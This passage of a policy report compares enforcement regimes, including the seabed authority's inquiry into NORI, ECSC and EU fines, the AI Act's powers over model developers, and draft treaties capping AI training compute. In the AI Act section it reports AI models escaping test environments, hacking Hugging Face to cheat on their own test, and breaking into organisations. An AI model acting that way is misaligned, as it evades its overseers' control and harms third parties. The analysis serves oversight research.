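The judges refused on 18 July, but they unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedure and questions well enough for NORI to respond. The Authority had argued that the inquiry fell within its discretion, which the convention bars the Chamber from reviewing. According to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), the judges replied that due process is "extraneous" to that discretion, so they could provisionally take the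 case.

Nauru's government called this a decision in NORI's favour, according to the Pacific news agency PINA, while Oceanographic Magazine's *Deep sea mining* described it as a ruling against the contractor. NORI failed to stop the inquiry but gained time, because the Council gave the commission until the end of the second part of its 2027 session to supply the information the judges had ordered. That is long after NOAA expects to decide.

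Greenpeace's Louisa Casson called the lawsuits a distraction tactic. Antsygina thinks they are partly that but also a genuine defence of contractors' rights, since the judges agreed unanimously that those rights deserved protection. That seems fair, because a regulator that can take away a valuable contract should have to tell the contractor what it has done wrong.

Two days after the order, the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, to July 2031. It had little choice, because the 1994 agreement requires it to extend a contract if the holder has worked in good faith but could not prepare for mining for reasons beyond its control, and the inquiry had found no breach. France, Germany and others put on record that the extension did not limit what the Authority could do later. Greenpeace had wanted the Council to refuse. TOML's contract runs out on 11 January 2027, so the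 Council will face the same question again.

### A firm with a willing home state

The Authority's powers would do little to stop an American mine. Its inspectors could not board an American ship without American consent, since a ship on the high seas is under its flag state's jurisdiction. The Authority would also receive no royalty from the mine.

The regulator's one real penalty would be to cancel NORI's and TOML's contracts. Under the condition *p* × *F* > *G*, even certain cancellation deters The Metals Company only if it would lose more than it expects to gain from American permits. In August 2025 the company valued its seabed projects at $23.6 billion, which may be far too optimistic. The contracts allow no mining, and the company wants to mine much of the same ground under American law. They are still useful to it as a fallback and because they keep other members' contractors off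 the sites, whereas an American licence excludes only American rivals.

To cancel the contracts, the Authority would also have to link NORI and TOML to their sister company's actions, because companies in the same group are legally separate. One of the Chamber's judges, Kriangsak Kittichaisaree, wrote that the final judgment may have to consider whether the group is misusing that separation to evade the treaty.

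Member states have more leverage than the Authority. The Metals Company is Canadian, and Greenpeace reports that the Swiss-Dutch firm Allseas has agreed to supply the technology for the American venture. Canada, Switzerland and the Netherlands all belong to the Authority and could forbid their companies to take part. Other members could refuse to buy the metal. But these governments would be opposing a project the White House wants, and American threats have already swayed members of the shipping agency. Commercial interests also discourage such action. In June 2025 Korea Zinc, a large smelting company from another member state, agreed to invest about $85 million in The Metals Company.

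The Authority's members are discussing whether a parent company should have to accept liability when a subsidiary receives a mining contract. That liability would let the Authority use the Chamber's judgments to pursue the parent's assets in any member state. The Authority still could not reach a group that kept its headquarters, ships and money in the United States.

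## The European Union as a regulator that can inspect and fine

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), a narrow body in charge of two industries, was the first of the organisations that later became the European Union. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded it by treaty in 1951. It began collecting its levy less than six months after it opened, whereas the International Seabed Authority has collected no royalties in thirty years.

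### The Coal and Steel Community

The High Authority, a body of nine officials, ran the ECSC from Luxembourg, and national governments could not give it instructions. Coal and steel companies paid it a levy directly, charged as a percentage of the average value of their output. The High Authority could set any rate up to 1% but needed approval from two-thirds of the governments to go higher. The rate peaked at 0.9% in 1953, when a company with output worth $50 million a year would have owed $450,000. The levy paid for research and for retraining miners who had lost their jobs. The steady income also made the High Authority creditworthy, and in 1954 the US government lent it $100 million.

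The High Authority could demand information from companies and send officials to check it. A company that withheld or falsified information risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company that broke the rules on prices risked a fine of up to twice the value of the sales involved.

The High Authority had no bailiffs, so it relied on national courts to collect its fines. They complied because the treaty left them almost nothing to decide, and it gave governments no lawful way to block a fine they disliked. Once a minister in each country had checked that the High Authority's decision was genuine, it had the same force as a judgment of that country's own courts. National judges could not consider whether the company deserved the fine. A company that objected had to go to the ECSC's own court in Luxembourg, which alone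 could suspend collection.

The Italian steelmaker San Michele challenged this arrangement in the 1960s. It refused to show officials its electricity bills, which would have helped them estimate how much steel it had made, and the High Authority fined it. The company argued that Italy's constitution did not allow a body outside the Italian legal system to punish an Italian firm. Italy's Constitutional Court rejected this argument in December 1965, partly because the company had been free to appeal in Luxembourg.

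Governments accepted such strong powers because they benefited from them immediately. France got a say over German coal and steel, which had supplied three invasions in seventy years. West Germany got rid of the Allied controls on its industry in the Ruhr and came under the same rules as the other members, an equality that the Baruch Plan had not offered the Soviet Union.

The High Authority was weaker when governments resisted. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, it asked them to approve production quotas, and they refused. But they approved quotas for steel in 1980, during a slump. The European Commission, which had taken over the High Authority's work in 1967, then fined steelmakers that exceeded their quotas, normally 75 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) for each extra tonne. The treaty expired in 2002, at the end of its fifty-year term.

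Euratom, which the same six states founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear material and has stronger rights than the IAEA. Its inspectors may go at any time to any place where someone handles such material. If an operator turns them away, the Commission can get an order from the EU's court or, in urgent cases, issue one itself. Euratom cannot fine a company, but it can take away the company's nuclear material or put outside managers in charge of the plant for up to four months. In 1990 it put outside managers in charge of a fuel factory at Lingen in Germany, which had lost track of uranium it shipped to the United States.

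### Dawn raids and cartel fines

The Commission now has similar powers over competition in almost every industry. If it suspects companies of fixing prices, its officials can arrive unannounced, copy files, question staff and seal rooms overnight. National police must help if the company resists. In countries that require a warrant, the judge may check that the raid is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not ask whether it is necessary. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its turnover for obstruction. The German energy company E.ON paid €38 million because someone broke a seal at its Munich offices during an inspection in 2006.

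For a cartel, the Commission starts from the company's yearly sales of the goods concerned:

fine = sales × rate × years + sales × entry charge

The rate can be up to 30%, and the entry charge is between 15 and 25%. A company that sold €100 million of cement a year during a five-year cartel would owe €120 million if the Commission set both at 20%. The Commission can adjust this for the company's behaviour, but the final fine may not exceed 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. If that turnover were €1 billion, the fine would be capped at €100 million.

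Inspectors usually have some information before a raid, and cartel members themselves can be a source. The first company to report a cartel pays no fine, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do. In 2016 the Commission fined four truck makers a total of €2.93 billion, while MAN, which had exposed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Self-reporting raises *p*, the chance of punishment, without adding inspectors.

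Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's General Court and then, on points of law, in the Court of Justice. These appeals can take many years. The Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the courts did not settle until 2024 that most of the Commission's case had failed. But a company has to pay at once or provide a bank guarantee while it appeals, so it gains much less from delay than a government does in a trade dispute. Because EU judges sometimes rule against the Commission, national courts can more easily collect its fines without reviewing them themselves.

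### Fining a government

Penalties on member states need more steps. Under Article 260 of the EU treaty, the Commission first has to win a case showing that the state has broken EU law. If the state still does not comply, the Commission goes back to the Court of Justice and asks for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. It proposes a figure with a formula:

daily penalty = basic rate × seriousness (1 to 20) × duration (1 to 3) × factor for the country's size

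At a basic rate of €3,000, a country with a size factor of 0.5 would pay €30,000 a day for a breach with a seriousness of 10 and a duration factor of 2. The judges can choose a different amount. They can penalise a government in the first case only if it failed to report how it had put an EU directive into national law.

Greece was the first country to pay. In 2000, eight years after the first judgment against it, Greece was still letting a rubbish dump in Crete pollute a ravine. The court fined it €20,000 a day until it closed the dump the following year.

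Hungary's penalty was far larger. In December 2020 the court ruled that Hungary was unlawfully preventing people from applying for asylum. In June 2024 it found that Hungary had not complied with that judgment and so imposed a final penalty of €200 million plus €1 million a day, much more than the Commission had requested.

The best-known penalties against Poland were interim. While a case is still running, the court can order a state to stop doing something and fine it for each day it disobeys.

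| Dispute | Kind of penalty | Amount | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland's Turów coal mine, on the Czech border, 2021–22 | Interim | €500,000 a day | Poland kept mining, owed about €68 million and settled with the Czech government |
| Poland's disciplinary chamber for judges, 2021–23 | Interim | €1 million a day, later halved | Poland replaced the chamber in 2022 and owed about €556 million in total |
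| Hungary's asylum rules, from 2024 | Final | €200 million, then €1 million a day | Viktor Orbán's government kept the rules and let the bill grow |

When a government will not pay these sums, the Commission deducts them from money it was about to send to the country, such as farm subsidies. It cannot have the government's property seized, because the EU treaty's clause on forced collection excludes states. The Commission has made such deductions from payments to both Poland and Hungary. Poland sued over them, and the General Court dismissed its cases in 2024 and 2025. Even Germany, which pays more into the EU budget than any other member, receives several billion euros a year that the Commission could reduce.

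The EU can almost certainly collect a penalty from a member state, but the penalty may be too small to change what the state does. Hungary's fine of €1 million a day over its asylum policy comes to €365 million a year, less than 0.2% of its national income, and Orbán's supporters liked the policy. The Commission had more influence over Poland through a separate decision to hold back tens of billions of euros in grants and loans until Polish judges were more independent. It released most of that money in 2024, after voters replaced the government.

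### What the AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this kind of direct enforcement to AI companies. Its strictest supervision covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Developers must document these models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, they must also test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents.

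The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based (clause reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Member governments enforce most of the act's other rules, but they do not vote on fines for these developers.

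Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over its documentation and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. A request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer is responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

If the documents are not enough, or if there may be a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult a board of national representatives. A panel of 60 scientists can also prompt an evaluation by sending the office an alert. According to the European Commission, most of the panel's members are academics, and no country may have more than three members.

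The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for access to a model's source code, the servers that host it, and its weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it). They can also ask to change the model's internal state while they are using it. Their access may equal or exceed that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. In a chemical plant, by contrast, the company covers its screens to limit what inspectors see.

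Unlike competition inspectors, officials enforcing these rules cannot search a company's offices. The AI Office therefore depends on the AI company to identify the right model and provide a true copy. A company might be able to hide a second, more dangerous model, much as Iraq hid its enrichment work. An insider could reveal it, though, and the Commission has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

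After an evaluation, the Commission can use Article 93 to demand that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the talks that may come first to a procedure in competition law. A company can offer to change its conduct, and the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter without a fine. In an emergency, the implementing regulation also allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

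### How a fine would work

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, ignoring a demand under Article 93, and refusing access to a model. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for violations involving information or access, but Article 101 sets the same cap for all four grounds.

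Christoph estimates that a fine at the 3% cap would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. That is a large sum, but the cap is well below the 10% allowed in competition law, and a company competing to lead in AI might expect to gain more than it could lose.

The Commission starts by opening proceedings and sending the company its preliminary findings. The company can see the evidence, except for the most sensitive documents, which are open only to its outside lawyers and experts. It has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and the period is paused while a court considers the case. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

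### The first four months

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, just after two security incidents. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment. They used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing.

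On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. His firm represents AI companies before the regulator, and he had found the office very cooperative until then. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, but said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

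On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that AI companies got their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case, according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A week later, Google said one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

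The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that escape human control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Five days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

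*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. The Commission has not yet fined an AI developer under these powers or ordered one to withdraw a model.

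After four months, it is too early to call this weak enforcement. For comparison, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, began imposing its main duties on the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against the social network X that December and issued its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, two years later. That was fairly quick for a new law, but AI developers can release several generations of models in two years.

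### Does the act cover an escape from a laboratory?

The AI Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped during tests, so several lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish either company. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

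The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. The company already had a duty to assess and reduce that model's systemic risk, and it would be odd if it could set the duty aside by calling a particular use of the model a test. Stan describes Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. The exemption would be hard to get around for a model that the company had never released.

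That would be a serious gap. A law about products naturally takes effect when a company sells something, but these models did damage before anyone bought access to them. A company could also train a powerful model in California, use it only for its own research and never offer it in Europe. Under the seabed treaty, inspectors have rights over an installation as soon as a contractor starts work. A regulator of frontier AI would need similar rights, with companies' duties starting at training.

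*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, who called current safeguards against AI threats "entirely inadequate". His criticism was not limited to Europe, and better enforcement of the act would not fully address it.

### A small staff

Estimates of the AI Office's staff depend on the date and which team is counted. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Stan counted 36 people in the unit responsible for evaluations in late July. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission announced 38 more staff a few days later.

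Christoph considers the office badly under-resourced and says few outside experts are qualified to test the most advanced models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The shortage is probably less severe than the IAEA's, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models. But those companies can pay far more than the Commission for the same specialists.

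Information from others can make up for some of this. Besides the whistleblower channel, companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission is also drafting enforcement procedures for finished AI products. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, asked for better protection for outsiders who provide information. The act has no equivalent of the cartel rule that spares the first company to confess. Such a rule would help less with AI, because a developer can skimp on safety without an accomplice who might report it.

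### Courts, budgets and the European market

The Commission can fine OpenAI without asking any government because national courts will collect the money from the company's European accounts, as they did for the High Authority in the 1950s. An international body could have the same support if its treaty required national courts to provide it, as the seabed convention does. That support would not help it collect from a company that kept its money in a country that had not joined the treaty or whose courts ignored it.

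Access to the European market gives the Commission power over companies that have few assets in the EU. The EU has about 450 million people, many of them rich by world standards, and AI companies have been reluctant to leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he retracted this within days. Earlier that spring, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

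But a company can withhold some products from the EU while still offering others there. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that could interpret images, blaming uncertainty over European rules, but continued to run Facebook and Instagram in the EU. If a fine or a safety rule cost a developer more than a model's European sales were worth, the developer could withhold that model too. Europeans would then lose a useful product and be no safer from the model, which would still run elsewhere.

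The companies' home government may also intervene, as governments did over the airline charge. McNeil reports that large European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the United States banned Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. The Commission has continued to investigate American AI companies, but it has not yet had to decide whether to impose an AI fine that would start a trade war.

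Budget transfers matter only for penalties on governments, and they are the part of the EU's system that a narrow body would find hardest to copy. The EU spends well over €150 billion a year, most of it through its members, so it always has money to withhold. The IAEA's regular budget is less than half a billion euros. A technology regulator would have money to withhold only if it distributed a good share of its levy to members, as the ozone treaty's fund distributes the contributions it receives.

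EU membership also covers so much else that few governments would leave over one penalty. Canada lost almost nothing by leaving the Kyoto Protocol, but to leave the EU, Hungary would have had to give up free trade with its neighbours, farm subsidies and its citizens' right to work in 26 other countries. The ECSC was much narrower, but its treaty ran for fifty years and had no withdrawal clause, and its six members were neighbouring countries that wanted closer ties for other reasons. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, have no comparable reason to accept a common court.

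## Draft treaties and agencies for advanced AI

The European Union can act against an AI company only if the company sells in Europe. Several researchers have designed international bodies that would reach further. The fullest text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI expects AI much more capable than humans to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. The draft bans building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A new International Superintelligence Agency would check that nobody builds it. MIRI stresses that its staff are not experts in international law and that many of the draft's numbers are guesses.

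### Limits on training and on chips

Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, so the draft limits the computing operations used to train it.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The state reports the run in advance, with the code, and the agency can refuse, monitor or pause it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, unless two-thirds of the agency's council exempts a safe use such as medical technology |

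The treaty would ban training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For further training of an existing model, the ban starts at 10²³. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. That is about twenty times the treaty's limit for new models.

To enforce the limits, the agency would track chips. The draft expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to sites declared to the agency. They would update their register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. At the declared sites, the agency could post inspectors and cameras, measure power use, and rerun some declared computing jobs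 elsewhere to see whether the results match. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the agency could not verify. The agency would also monitor chip factories so that new chips could not disappear on their way to a data centre.

The 16-chip limit makes a large secret training run very slow. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and 16 of them about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, so reaching the ban would take

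10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

At half of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take four. But the same cluster could exceed the lower limit on further training in about five months without being monitored.

Better training methods would also weaken the limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁴ operations to reach would take about 4 × 10²² three years later. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, and requires each state to punish its researchers for breaking the rules. The agency could interview researchers and place auditors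 in risky organisations. Compliance with the research restrictions would be the hardest part of the treaty to check, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research.

### Inspections without a veto

The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others, elected for two years. It would decide almost everything by majority, and no member would have a veto.

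Eight council votes would be enough to order a challenge inspection. Any party could request one, but the council could also act on a whistleblower's report or its own staff's analysis, so it would not need a government willing to make the accusation. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, whereas inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may wait 108 hours after they arrive. During those 24 hours, officials could watch the site and search anyone who left it. A party would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, although the council could change that limit by majority vote. The inspected state would have to approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved people, but a state that approved very few could still cause delays.

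A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council then finds a breach, it can order more monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

The agency could not impose sanctions or fine a state or company. If a government refused to hand over its chips, the agency would depend on other governments to respond. It would also have no levy. Its parties would pay dues on a scale derived from the UN's, and the draft contains no penalty for falling behind. Arrears already cause problems for the IAEA, which has a much smaller job than monitoring every large data centre in the world around the clock.

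### A council of two

Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, published a revised version in November 2025 with the same thresholds but very different politics.

| | Draft published with the book | November 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | 15 members | The United States and China, which may add others |
| Decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Training runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
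| Budget | All parties pay | Council members pay |
| Amendments | Every party must accept them | The council decides |

Under the revised version, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, could each block a challenge inspection of itself or an official finding that it had cheated. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have removed the great powers' veto over atomic matters. The revised version would rely instead on the two countries' suspicion of each other. Each would run its own intelligence effort, and the technical staff would have to share everything they learned with both.

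This version is close to how the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles, and it is probably the more realistic of the two. But it is much less attractive to other countries. France or India, for example, would have to accept limits on its AI industry from a council that gave it no seat and could amend the agreement without its consent.

### Permission to use force

Both versions allow "protective actions" against a state or company that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the state has joined. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, force is meant to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other parties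 promise not to retaliate.

Any state party with "credible evidence" could attack alone without the council's prior permission, and the council would review the attack afterwards. In the November version, the United States and China could each veto the result of that review. The texts also presume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a run well below the scale of GPT-4 could count as such an attempt.

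Scher and colleagues argue that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone, so the treaty must prevent every violation. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. A government that wrongly believes superintelligence will serve it won't be deterred by the technology's dangers, so other states' response has to deter it. No ordinary penalty could outweigh the gain it expects, but destroying its chips would remove that gain. They also note that states attack dangerous programmes without such a treaty, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025. They think that writing the practice into a treaty would make the threat clearer and its misuse easier to recognise.

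The legal basis is weak. Both texts cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may arise later, and training a model is not an armed attack. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Parties might be able to consent in advance to strikes on their own territory. Members of the African Union have similarly agreed to intervention against genocide and other grave crimes, although lawyers dispute whether such consent still holds if the government objects at the time. A state outside the treaty would not have given this consent, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

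Attacking data centres also risks war. A nuclear-armed government would be unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate if its data centres were attacked, and a state outside the treaty would never have made one. The evidence used to justify an attack could be wrong, as it was about Iraq in 2003. Force can also destroy the inspections it is supposed to support. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran as a precedent, but the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's most highly enriched uranium since then. Inspectors could likewise lose track of chips if a state moved them before an air raid. Scher and colleagues do say that precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it works.

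The threat of force is most believable against small states, but if a treaty included both the United States and China, its members could probably stop most small states by refusing to sell them chips. Threatening force against the United States or China adds little to the deterrence that already exists between them.

### Leaving the treaty

A state could leave either version by giving 12 months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would remain subject to protective actions after it left. The withdrawal clause is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

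The clause depends on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or placing data centres in third countries that could seize them. These would work without a vote or a war, but a government would have to trust its rivals not to switch off its chips during an unrelated dispute.

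Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, because members would need to be free to respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He assumes that nobody can switch off anyone else's chips and that the main consequence of cheating is a damaged reputation. If so, a long notice period would mostly constrain honest members. But a short one would leave inspectors very little time to account for a departing state's chips.

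Finke also looked at how comparable treaties end, including the main nuclear agreements and the ozone treaty. None specifies when its goal has been met and it should lapse. This omission matters more for AI, since a permanent ban would give up large benefits. He suggests limiting AI for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

### Agencies with less coercive power

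Other designs leave most of the coercion to national governments. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency above national regulators. The regulators would approve large training runs and test models, and the agency would harmonise their standards and check their compliance. He expects the agency to grow slowly out of cooperation between the national institutes that already test AI models. It would begin by comparing companies' published safety policies with what they do, and would inspect data centres only in its last phase. This pace is realistic for diplomacy, since the IAEA's standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after its founding, but it may be much too slow for AI.

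In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify whole countries. It would judge whether each government regulates its AI companies properly, much as the Financial Action Task Force judges controls on money laundering, but would not regulate the companies itself. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Customs officers already enforce trade restrictions, so these would need no new police force. But the organisation would find it hard to withhold a certificate from the United States, because the other members would then have to restrict trade in the AI products they use most.

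Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty". National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it during development. If they found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the national government would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military models too, and unlike some other proposals, it would not exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential.

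Their treaty has no penalty for a government that lets a dangerous project continue. An institute would also face pressure to approve a model that its own government regarded as vital to national security. The paper suggests that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, which would help detect violations but not punish them. Researchers also disagree on where such a treaty should start to apply. The thresholds in the proposals the paper reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

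The least coercive proposal is the International AI Governance Organisation (IAIGO). Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* limits it to preventing catastrophes and leaves out privacy, bias and competition because governments disagree too much about them. States, companies, researchers and civil society would run it together, and the EU would lead its creation.

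IAIGO would enforce its rules through APIs, the connections through which other companies' software uses a model. It would keep a register of the APIs for high-risk models, and anyone who broke its principles could be removed from the register or lose the digital keys that give access. Governments would not have to carry out these penalties, which could work quickly against a customer who misuses a model but would do much less against a developer. Developers issue the keys, so IAIGO would need their cooperation or a law that compelled it. Bayer acknowledges that unregistered APIs and private systems could escape enforcement. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 were being used inside the company, so revoking customers' keys would have made no difference.

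### Chip supply as exclusion

The supply of advanced AI chips is at least as concentrated as the supply of CFCs was when the ozone treaty cut off trade with non-members. Belfield notes that each sensitive good in the nuclear trade has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. The key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

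His Secure Chips Agreement would use this position to support the International AI Agency. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Sales could resume if the country's compliance improved. Countries would find it hard to avoid the penalty by stockpiling, because chips become outdated within a few years and a company needs each new generation to stay at the frontier. Most of the electronics trade would be unaffected, since only about one in 400,000 chips made is this advanced.

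Features built into the chips could help where customs controls fail. Belfield describes one technique that checks a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the response, which takes slightly longer to arrive if the chip has been smuggled to another continent. Another technique makes the chip slow down or stop unless it keeps receiving a signed approval, so members could apply exclusion to chips they had already sold. Both techniques would need new hardware and would not work on older chips already in use.

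*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes further than the Secure Chips Agreement. Its agency would normally refuse any sale of AI chips, or of the machines that make them, to a non-party. Even sales of those machines between parties would need approval, which would depend partly on how likely the buyer was to leave the treaty.

China is the hard case. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He argues that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. But exclusion encourages smuggling, domestic chip production and methods that need fewer chips. Finke cites a figure that puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones after more than three years of controls. The controls may have widened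 that gap, but they did not keep China from developing advanced models.

The governments that control the suppliers would also decide whether to cut off a country's chips, and the agency could only ask them to do so. Chip exclusion would therefore be a fairly strong tool against a country like the United Arab Emirates, which imports its chips, but a very weak one against the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the chips.

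### Taxes on AI

None of these proposals gives an international body a levy, although politicians and economists have proposed several taxes on AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the American ones. Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

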